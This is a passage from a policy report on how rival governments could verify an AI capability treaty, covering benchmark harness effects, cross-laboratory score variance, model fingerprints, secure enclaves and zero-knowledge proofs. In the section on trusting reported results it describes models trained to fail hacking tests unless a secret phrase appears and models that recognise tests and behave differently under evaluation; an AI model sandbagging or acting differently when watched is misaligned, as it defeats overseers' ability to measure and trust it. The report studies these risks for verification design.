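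A lasting agreement would therefore need a way to replace its tests without renegotiating the limit. The treaty could describe the danger in words, such as a model independently attacking a defended company network, and put the current test in an annex that technical experts may change. The experts would keep harder tests in reserve and switch to one when, say, the best model passed the old test 90% of the time. To convert the limit to the new test, they would have to run both tests on several models that anyone can download. If the old limit was 50%, and a model that scored 50% on the old test scored 15% on the new one, the new limit would be 15%.

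Each switch would add error. With 62 attempts, a score of about 15% has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 25%, so the new limit could be noticeably stricter or looser than the old one. Testers could narrow the interval with more attempts and more reference models, but after several switches nobody could be sure the limit still matched the original danger. Someone would also have to keep the reserve tests secret from developers, who could otherwise train on them, while letting both governments inspect them closely enough to trust them.

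The agreement must also define what counts as the same model, since the two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers test again after any material change in training, tools or form of release. That would catch most improvements but would require many more tests, and the two governments would still have to agree on which changes are material.

Finally, the governments would need to decide what happens if they cannot agree on a new test. If the old one stayed in force, models could keep improving above the line and no one could tell how dangerous they had become. If it lapsed, there would be no limit. A stricter option would bar the release of any model too capable for the old test to measure until a new test was ready. This would give both governments a reason to agree quickly, but it would amount to a pause on the most advanced models, which Bessent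 has ruled out.

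## Whether separate evaluators reach the same result

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. If a treaty had capped scores at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model was legal.

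### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can finish all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

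The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At matching settings the gap is still very large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
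| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter scores higher in all six comparisons, by at least 36 points. Random error would sometimes favor one harness and sometimes the other, and OpenAI puts the noise in most evaluations at a few percentage points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If ARC Prize ran the Standard harness a hundred more times at maximum effort, the figure would be more precise but still near 62.7%, far from 99%.

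Whether a measurement is biased depends on the question it is meant to answer. The Standard harness greatly underestimates what a well-equipped user could get out of Astra, but it is the fairer choice for comparing Astra with another company's model under equal conditions. Many news reports confused the two questions by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had measured with the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

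A government worried about misuse would want to know how a model performs for a well-equipped user, but it would then depend on the developer's own tools. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia.

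### What happened when governments ran the same test

The international network of government AI institutes has compared results on a smaller scale. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. One test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for which all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

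According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the first scores were 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams then exchanged code and logs and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on how much the model could write and their software extracted the final answer from the text differently. Once they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9.

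On SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage of text, some of them unanswerable, the teams wrote their instructions differently on purpose:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American team had also spent extra time improving its instructions. The 9.4-point gap between the Washington and London results is more than 20 times either team's stated margin of error. Neither team had made a mistake, and more runs would not have closed the gap.

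The arithmetic result is encouraging, but agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than agreement before it. Debugging changed only Singapore's score, which had been the furthest from the others. Teams that look for errors until their numbers match may miss errors they all share. The network drew a similar lesson and suggested that institutes register their methods before testing. GSM8K was also an easy test, and when a model gets 96% of the questions right, laboratories' scores have little room to differ.

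Later exercises looked at harder problems, including how to mark answers. In automated tests, a second AI model often marks them (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's second exercise, in which Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions were written to get help with crimes, privacy violations and the like. The AI marker's results differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the languages. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the AI marker rated as acceptable.

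Human markers also had difficulties. A Canadian reviewer pointed out that a question meant to test for copyright violation no longer did so in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. American and Chinese testers would meet many more answers that are acceptable under one country's law but not the other's.

The third exercise, published in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), tested *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of its two parts, on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues found that one AI marker disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41% (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The AI markers were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin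 they were stricter. If an American laboratory tested a model in English and a Chinese one tested it in Mandarin, such a marker could make the same model look more dangerous in the Chinese test.

For the part on hacking, the British, EU and Australian institutes used 119 published exercises and two open-weight models. All three began with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then each changed some settings and kept the rest fixed. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the score of one model but not the other. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the results.

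These findings suggest that a protocol does not need to specify every detail, at least for models of this ability. But both models were fairly weak. Stronger models kept improving well beyond 2.5 million tokens in AISI's tests of simulated company networks, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could understate what such models can do.

The scoring rule could matter more than any of these settings. In one of the two sets of hacking exercises, each model had mixed results on about half of the tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing in others. A laboratory that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would therefore report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts. Faults in the test computers were also common, appearing in 13% to 40% of the tasks a model failed, depending on the model and the benchmark.

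The institutes divided the hacking test variations among themselves, so the results show the effect of settings more than differences between institutes. The 2024 pilot still appears to be the clearest published comparison of governments' scores, and it involved three friendly governments whose experts met every week.

### What the network has agreed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a move towards rigorous and comparable evaluation and away from a narrower focus on safety institutions. China is still not a member.

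In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which AISI summarises:

- decide what an evaluation is for before building it
- report methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
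- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty, and use realistic test conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

The eight points settle so little that a Chinese laboratory could easily accept them all. Two institutes could follow every point and still report scores of 73% and 83% for the same model, as long as each explained its instructions.

The members left five questions open: the need for risk models, what to prioritise with limited money and time, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole system and not only the model inside it. By July, Singapore's institute had published an answer on testing systems, France's on priorities and Canada's on disclosure, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute favours openness but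 would withhold sensitive material, such as data on chemical, biological or cyber dangers, the subjects on which Washington and Beijing would most need to compare methods.

The network also finished its first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), in July. It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities, make results comparable and keep logs. Its scope is modest, since it deals with existing automated tests and mostly with measures of capability. The members plan to turn to agents next.

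Beijing may not see the network as neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Cai Cuihong's objection to joining frameworks that the United States defines alone would apply here. The two countries could still use the network's methods, most of which are public, in a separate exercise.

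### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models on its own. NIST, which houses CAISI, says Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In its first such evaluation, in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. On Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0%, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also tested whether Kimi repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it repeated about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Such a test is legitimate for an American buyer, but it would not help a joint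 technical exercise.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, describes its methods in more detail. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented computers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and checked this set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It had also committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad.

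To combine nine benchmarks in five fields, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Opus would therefore succeed about 75% of the time on a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with models only about two months old, including Opus 4.6.

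Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. These are simple averages of CAISI's published scores:

| Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics (five) | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| Hacking, software and abstract reasoning (four) | 49.0% | 62.0% |

An evaluator who looked only at science and mathematics would have ranked DeepSeek slightly ahead. The examination method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fits badly when a model is strong in some fields and weak in others. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would have changed the eight-month estimate.

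Two of the four tests on which DeepSeek trailed use questions that are not public. CAISI has good reason to use such questions, since a model can do well on public ones because they were in its training data. But one of the two tests, PortBench, is CAISI's own, and a Chinese laboratory could not repeat it. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, harness and token limits. The hacking score of 32%, which would matter most for a treaty, is estimated from only some of the tasks.

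A Chinese official would also have reason to doubt CAISI's evaluations even when the method is sound, because CAISI is a competitor's agency whose mandate includes assessing "adversary AI systems". An American official would have similar reason to doubt a Chinese ranking of American models.

### Who can test whose models

CAISI did not need permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro because the model is open-weight. American testers can run it without the company seeing their questions, and they could also remove its safeguards through further training.

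Chinese laboratories can do this with open American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not with the strongest American models, which are closed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China, though Liu and colleagues included five American models in their tests, so access is possible. But testers who reach a model through its developer's servers have to send the developer every question, cannot confirm which version they are testing, and cannot switch off the safeguards. A low hacking score might mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it refused to try.

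If each government tested the other's models in this way, Chinese models would get the more thorough examination, and Beijing could fairly object. A calibration exercise can avoid this problem by using only open-weight models, because it compares testing laboratories, not models. But that leaves out the strongest American models.

### How a joint calibration exercise could work

The two governments could start with tasks that teach nobody anything dangerous:

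1. **Pick the models.** Each laboratory would test one American and one Chinese open-weight model. It would check a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that they are identical, and run them at the same numerical precision.
2. **Pick the tasks.** These could include repairing software, translating programs from one language to another, and hacking exercises that are already public. The models may have seen some of these tasks in training, but this would affect every laboratory equally.
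3. **Write the protocol.** It would fix the items that caused trouble in the 2024 pilot, including token limits and the way software reads answers. It would also fix the number of attempts, the treatment of crashed runs and the scoring of attempts in which a model cheats.
4. **Run the tests blind.** Each laboratory would send its results to a third party before seeing anyone else's. Singapore's institute has run two of the network's exercises and would be a plausible choice.
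5. **Exchange the logs.** The laboratories would trace each difference to its cause, revise the protocol, and run it again on new tasks.

The new tasks matter because laboratories can make their numbers match on old ones. The blind tests should also come in two rounds. In the first, each laboratory uses its own harness, which shows how much the laboratories differ in skill and approach. In the second, they all use the same harness, which shows how much disagreement remains.

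As a further check, the organisers could also test a copy of the model that they have deliberately weakened, for instance by blocking the final answer in a random quarter of attempts. If the original solves 60% of the tasks, the weakened copy should solve about 45%. If a laboratory tested both without knowing which was which and found no difference, there would be a problem with its method. This gives the organisers a known difference to test against, although nobody knows a model's true ability in the way engineers knew the yield of the LONGSHOT explosion.

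### Why more runs would not be enough

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%. If a laboratory tests it with about 156 independent attempts, the score will vary by about 4 points from one such test to the next. Suppose also that scores vary by about 9 points between laboratories because their harnesses and instructions differ. Both figures are standard deviations in an invented example, but 9 points is not extreme. The three institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and scores from the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses were at least 36 points apart.

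If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add:

total = √(4² + 9²) = √97 ≈ 9.8

If each laboratory makes four times as many attempts, its own variation falls to 2 points, but the total only falls to √(2² + 9²) ≈ 9.2. Even unlimited attempts would only reduce the total to 9, the part due to differences between laboratories. Within one laboratory, that part is a bias that repeats in every run, so the laboratory cannot detect it from its own results.

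The effect on a treaty is large. Suppose the limit is 50% and one laboratory tests the model. The parties set the breach line so that a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of failing. The last column gives the chance of catching a model whose true rate is 60%:

| Set-up | Variation within a laboratory | Variation between laboratories | Total | Chance of catching a 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
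| 156 attempts | 4 | 9 | 9.8 | 26% |
| 625 attempts | 2 | 9 | 9.2 | 29% |
| Unlimited attempts | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 30% |
| 156 attempts, differences between laboratories halved | 4 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 51% |
| 156 attempts, no differences between laboratories | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 80% |

Halving the differences between laboratories helps far more than any number of extra attempts. It may also be cheaper, since one Standard harness run of ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost ARC Prize about $26,000.

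Averaging results from several laboratories can also reduce the error. With four laboratories, the total error in this example would fall from 9.8 points to 4.9, but only if their errors were independent. If all four used the Standard harness for Astra, they would agree closely on a score near 63%, but all would understate what the model can do. A shared protocol makes results comparable, but someone still has to check that it measures the right thing.

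An exercise with one laboratory from each country would be too small, because with only two scores the true spread between laboratories could be anywhere from less than half the estimate to about thirty times as large. With eight laboratories, the range narrows to between about two-thirds of the estimate and twice as large. Including four from each country would also show whether American and Chinese laboratories differ more from each other than laboratories within one country do. Even then, in this example, a national difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

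### How chemical weapons inspectors check their laboratories

The United States and China already accept a system of this kind for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, relies on a group of national laboratories, including laboratories in both countries, to analyse samples from inspections.

To qualify, a laboratory must pass regular *proficiency tests*. The organisers prepare samples containing chemicals known only to them, and the laboratory has 15 days to report what it finds. It needs at least two A grades and one B in its three most recent tests. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample, because in a real case that mistake could lead to a false accusation. A laboratory whose results get worse can lose its status. When inspectors send out real samples, at least two qualified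 laboratories analyse them.

Governments could copy several parts of this for AI by repeating the calibration exercise every six months, suspending laboratories that do badly, and requiring results from two laboratories, one in each country, before anyone alleges a breach. The rule on false reports would also transfer, so a laboratory that reported a clear difference between two identical copies of a model would fail.

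The comparison is limited because AI testers have to measure how capable a model is, and no organiser knows the true figure. In the chemical tests, laboratories have to say whether a compound is present, and the organisers know the answer because they put it there. The chemicals on the treaty's lists also rarely change, while AI tests would need new tasks and new models for almost every round.

The history of the chemical weapons treaty partly supports the measurement-first view. Laboratories began comparing their results on shared samples several years before governments signed the treaty in 1993. But negotiations were already under way, so the comparisons helped prepare a treaty that governments wanted.

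### Which results would matter

The case for starting with measurement would be stronger if laboratories in both countries, working blind on new tasks, got results within a few points of each other. If the differences between them fell from 9 points to 3, the total error in the example would be 5 points, and one test would catch the 60% model about 64% of the time. Matching results would be stronger evidence if the laboratories used their own harnesses. If the results matched only when the laboratories ran identical software, a treaty would need software that both governments trusted and someone to approve every update.

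It would also help if evaluators' results still agreed when they tested a new model. The network's exercises suggest that many settings matter little for weak models, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the harness matters enormously for a strong one. Two laboratories that get the same results on this year's open models might therefore get different results on next year's.

Large gaps between laboratories' scores that nobody could explain after exchanging logs would count against the proposal. It would be worse if the gaps followed nationality, with each country's laboratories reporting lower scores for their own side's model. American and Soviet seismologists divided by nationality in much the same way in 1959.

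Matching results on harmless tasks would not show whether laboratories can agree about dangerous capabilities, which is the most important test. They may agree on how well a model repairs software but disagree on how well it attacks a power company, because measuring the latter depends much more on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, which both sides would keep partly secret. The governments could check this by adding one moderately sensitive hacking task in a later round and seeing whether the laboratories' results differed more.

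The exercise uses public models and harmless tasks and costs either government little. If Washington or Beijing refused to take part, fear of losing secrets would therefore be a poor explanation, and the view that politics comes first would look stronger. If both took part and their results agreed closely, but they showed no more interest in a limit than before, that would count against the measurement-first proposal more than a failed test would, because a laboratory can fix a bad protocol.

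## Whether a rival could trust a reported test result

In a calibration exercise, every laboratory tests the same model and nobody gains by cheating, but under a treaty the model would come from a developer that wants it to pass. Suppose Chinese testers run the agreed hacking test on an American model, and it retrieves 30 of the 100 files when the limit is 50. With a good protocol, both governments can accept that result for that model on that day. The Chinese government would still have to work out whether it could infer anything from the result about the models American companies actually use.

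### What a good test leaves open

The result could mislead Beijing in four ways even if the testers did everything right:

- The developer handed over a weaker model than the one its customers or its own engineers use.
- Nobody drew out the model's full ability. The testers may have lacked time or skill, or the developer may have trained the model to fail hacking tasks unless the instructions contain a secret phrase.
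- The developer, or the army, has another model that it never mentioned.
- The model behaves differently in a test than it does in ordinary use.

Baker and colleagues similarly divide the inspectors' work into four checks: that a developer's account of what its chips did is accurate, that the declared models have the required properties, that known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. An evaluation helps only with the second. Since a cheater will look for the weakest check, the system is only about as strong as that check. If inspectors would catch an over-limit model 95% of the time when they test it, but would notice a hidden one only 20% of the time, a government that wants to cheat will hide its model. Improving the test to 99% would not make that government easier to catch.

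Researchers have begun to measure how well models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models read transcripts of AI sessions and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real session, the four open-source models gave the test the higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The leading closed models also scored well above chance.

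*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that a model's ability to spot a test and its tendency to act differently in one can diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides of whether recognising a test affects behaviour, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Because the evidence is mixed, treaty negotiators could not assume that good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use. One option is an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes. Testers might report, for example, that a model did not attack other machines under stated conditions, and how often it showed signs of recognising the test.

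### Tying the result to one model

Of the four problems, model swapping has the most developed remedy. A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing one parameter among billions produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish its model's fingerprint before the test without revealing the model, which commits it to that model. Testers calculate the fingerprint of the file they receive, and inspectors later do the same for the file running in the developer's data centre. If all three match, the developer is using the model that passed.

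Checking the file in the data centre is the hard part, because someone the rival trusts has to get inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose doing this check with software. A protected computer would load the model that customers use, compare its fingerprint with the one in a public log of test results, and run it only if the two match. Customers would receive a signed record with each answer. To cover a whole product, however, the company would have to serve every customer from such computers.

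Fingerprints can also be too strict, because companies often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, and the compressed copy has a new fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues propose that a protected computer do the compression and sign a statement that the small file came from the large one. But the compressed copy may perform differently. In their experiment, a compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version on a standard set-up answered 58.9% correctly. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a shorter limit on how much text the model could take in.

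A fingerprint of the model doesn't identify the harness used in the test. ARC Prize's two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra came from the same model. A treaty would also need fingerprints of the harness, the standing instructions and the safeguards, and developers change those far more often than they train a new model.

### Who runs the test

The simplest arrangement is for each government to test its own companies' models and send the other the scores. The rival would learn little beyond the score and the other government's willingness to vouch for it, though a false score might later be exposed and embarrass that government. Each government would also need to have the results. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord six technology companies signed in September appears to leave most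 safety testing to the companies. China's government has more authority over its companies. Self-reporting would also be lopsided, because Washington could repeat the tests on China's open-weight models, while Beijing could not repeat them on America's closed ones.

Each side could instead test the other's models under supervision, either through the developer's servers or in a room at its offices. The testers would then choose the questions and try to elicit the model's abilities themselves, so Beijing would no longer depend on how hard an American company had tried to do so. Beijing would still not know which model had answered. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them special treatment, though they think this may be difficult.

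Supervised testing also reveals a lot to both sides. The developer learns from the questions what the rival worries about and perhaps how much it knows. The testers learn what the model is good at, and could keep any working attack code it writes for them. Before testing could start, both governments would need the legal power to make companies admit a rival's testers, and rules on whether those testers may train the model further.

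Physical access would solve part of the identity problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspections of data centres can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. An inspector could watch an engineer copy the model from a randomly chosen server and calculate its fingerprint. Moscow did not accept a foreign cable beside its bombs until 1987, and a company might find it no easier to accept a foreign inspector among its servers.

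A third party, such as Singapore's institute, could test both countries' models. It would have less reason than either rival to distort the results, and neither rival would see the other's models or questions. But it would hold both countries' secrets, making it a target for every capable intelligence service. It would also need expert knowledge of cyberattacks and pathogens, which Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to supply. To test a model without relying on the developer's servers, it would need the model's parameters. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that, to their knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's parameters to keep a test secret.

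### Running a secret test on a secret model

The remaining arrangement is to run the agreed test on hardware that neither side can alter. Engineers have built much of what this needs for cloud computing, where customers want to use a company's computers without letting the company see their data. A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer that protects whatever runs inside it, even from the computer's owner. A test in one would go roughly like this:

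1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so a technician who read the memory would see only noise.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip takes its fingerprint, and then signs the whole list. Both sides compare the list with fingerprints they have calculated themselves from published source code.
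4. The developer encrypts its model, and the tester its questions, in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The test runs only after both have approved.
6. The result comes out, and the enclave shuts down and destroys the key.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the chip also signs a record linking the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. This would stop a developer from quoting the score for a different model, or a tester from later claiming to have used other questions.

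The developer can limit leaks by allowing only the score to leave. A score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, which is too little to smuggle out a model. Code is harder to handle, because each side may not want to reveal trade secrets in its software. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

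The published demonstrations have become more serious since 2024, when the nonprofit OpenMined ran a first pilot with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic:

| Demonstration | Model and test | Speed and cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five biology questions | Not the aim | Neither side had anything valuable to protect |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary AI chip; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 | Ran on general-purpose processors; the compressed model scored lower |
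| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms | Less than 5% slower, by Nvidia's estimate | One Nvidia H100 chip; evaluators could not inspect all of the code |

The 2026 test is the most relevant to rivals, because both the model and the questions were valuable secrets. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, encrypted the prompts and marked the answers. Singapore's institute ran its own private prompts in the same way. The organisations involved wanted to work together. Even so, Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing.

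None of these demonstrations comes close to the tests a treaty would need. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 13 such chips, and Trask and colleagues' next milestone is linking many protected chips. All three demonstrations also used questions and answers, while tests of the hacking abilities that worry governments involve an agent working for hours on a simulated network. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues reached, one attempt using the 100 million tokens AISI allows would take about 20 months. They expect protected AI chips to reduce the cost to as little as five times that of ordinary chips.

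*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing tools that are possible and those that have been deployed. Governments also have domestic reasons to close this gap. Bucknall and colleagues note that audits whose results others can check would help a state build trust in its own AI systems.

### Why rivals would distrust the chip

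An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the computer's owner do not work together against them. Google developed the model in the 2026 demonstration, owned the computers, and ran the service that signed and checked the record. Half of the 30 researchers who wrote up the demonstration work at Google. The researchers acknowledge that relying on Google's own service requires others to trust the company more. They also say that outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system from its source code, and that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. AVERI had little reason to fear that Google and the chip makers Intel and Nvidia would conspire to steal its prompts, but China's Ministry of State Security would assume that they might if Washington asked them to.

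The same suspicion would apply to Chinese chips. Huawei has announced enclave features for its AI chips, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' hardware so that each party can rely on the record it trusts. If an Nvidia enclave and a Huawei enclave both reported 30 files, each government would have a result from a chip made by its own side. But each added maker's chip would also hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any of them could expose those secrets.

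Flaws in chip security features are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel and AMD security features in 2024. They also mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high official certification. Manufacturers cannot repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory. A state that holds the hardware and has years to study it would be a far stronger attacker than a student.

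Baker and colleagues describe a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides guard physically. The testing country would supply, secure and operate the machines so that it could trust the result. The host country would control the building, search people as they left, block radio signals and make sure that only the agreed information got out. This would protect the tester from false results and the host from leaks, without either having to trust the other's chips. Nobody appears to have built such a cluster for rival states. Americans testing in Shanghai would need their own government's permission to bring advanced chips into China, and the FBI would want to closely examine any machines that Chinese testers brought to California.

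### Proof by mathematics

A rival could rely on a mathematical proof instead of trusting chips. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer runs its model and produces a short certificate proving that the answer came from the model it committed to. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends this to evaluation results. The public part of its proof contains the model's design, the test sequences, a commitment to the parameters and the claimed result. The auditor learns that the committed model achieved that result and nothing more about its parameters. Because the test sequences are public, the developer sees them too, so the method would suit a public benchmark much better than a secret test of hacking or biology.

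These proofs are also very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving one run of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an old model, takes 388 seconds, though checking the proof takes just over two seconds. *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of 803 seconds per run for the 13-billion-parameter version, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. If every token needed its own run, proving one 100-million-token hacking attempt at that rate would take about 2,500 years of machine time. Using many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

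There are ways to speed this up, but they have drawbacks. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, and a verifier can check a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. Leading models are much larger. The faster protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* needs only milliseconds, because the developer reveals a few sampled paths through the model instead of proving the whole computation. It rests on a weaker assumption, roughly that one model's internal values will not pass for another's. The revealed paths also include some of the model's parameters, which a company would probably not want to show a rival.

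Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed model scored 30 on these questions with this harness. A better harness might have raised the score to 60, and the proof would not rule that out.

### Inspecting warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, an inspector has to confirm that the sealed container holds one without learning how the warhead works. An *information barrier* is a closed instrument designed for this. Its detectors measure radiation from the container, and its electronics compare the readings with agreed values and show only a yes or a no. Mykkeltveit (2012) explains that inspectors would also use other techniques to track each container, so that nobody could swap the contents. An enclave that releases only a score works on the same principle, and the fingerprint serves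 the same purpose as the tracking.

The most ambitious attempt was the Trilateral Initiative, by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It ran from 1996 to 2002 and aimed to let the agency monitor material from weapons while it was still in secret forms, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. According to Rockwood, the parties negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001 and made substantial progress on how inspections would work at particular sites. After elections in both countries, the new leaders decided to "call it a success, and walk away", in Shea's words. Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype for plutonium in 2009. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

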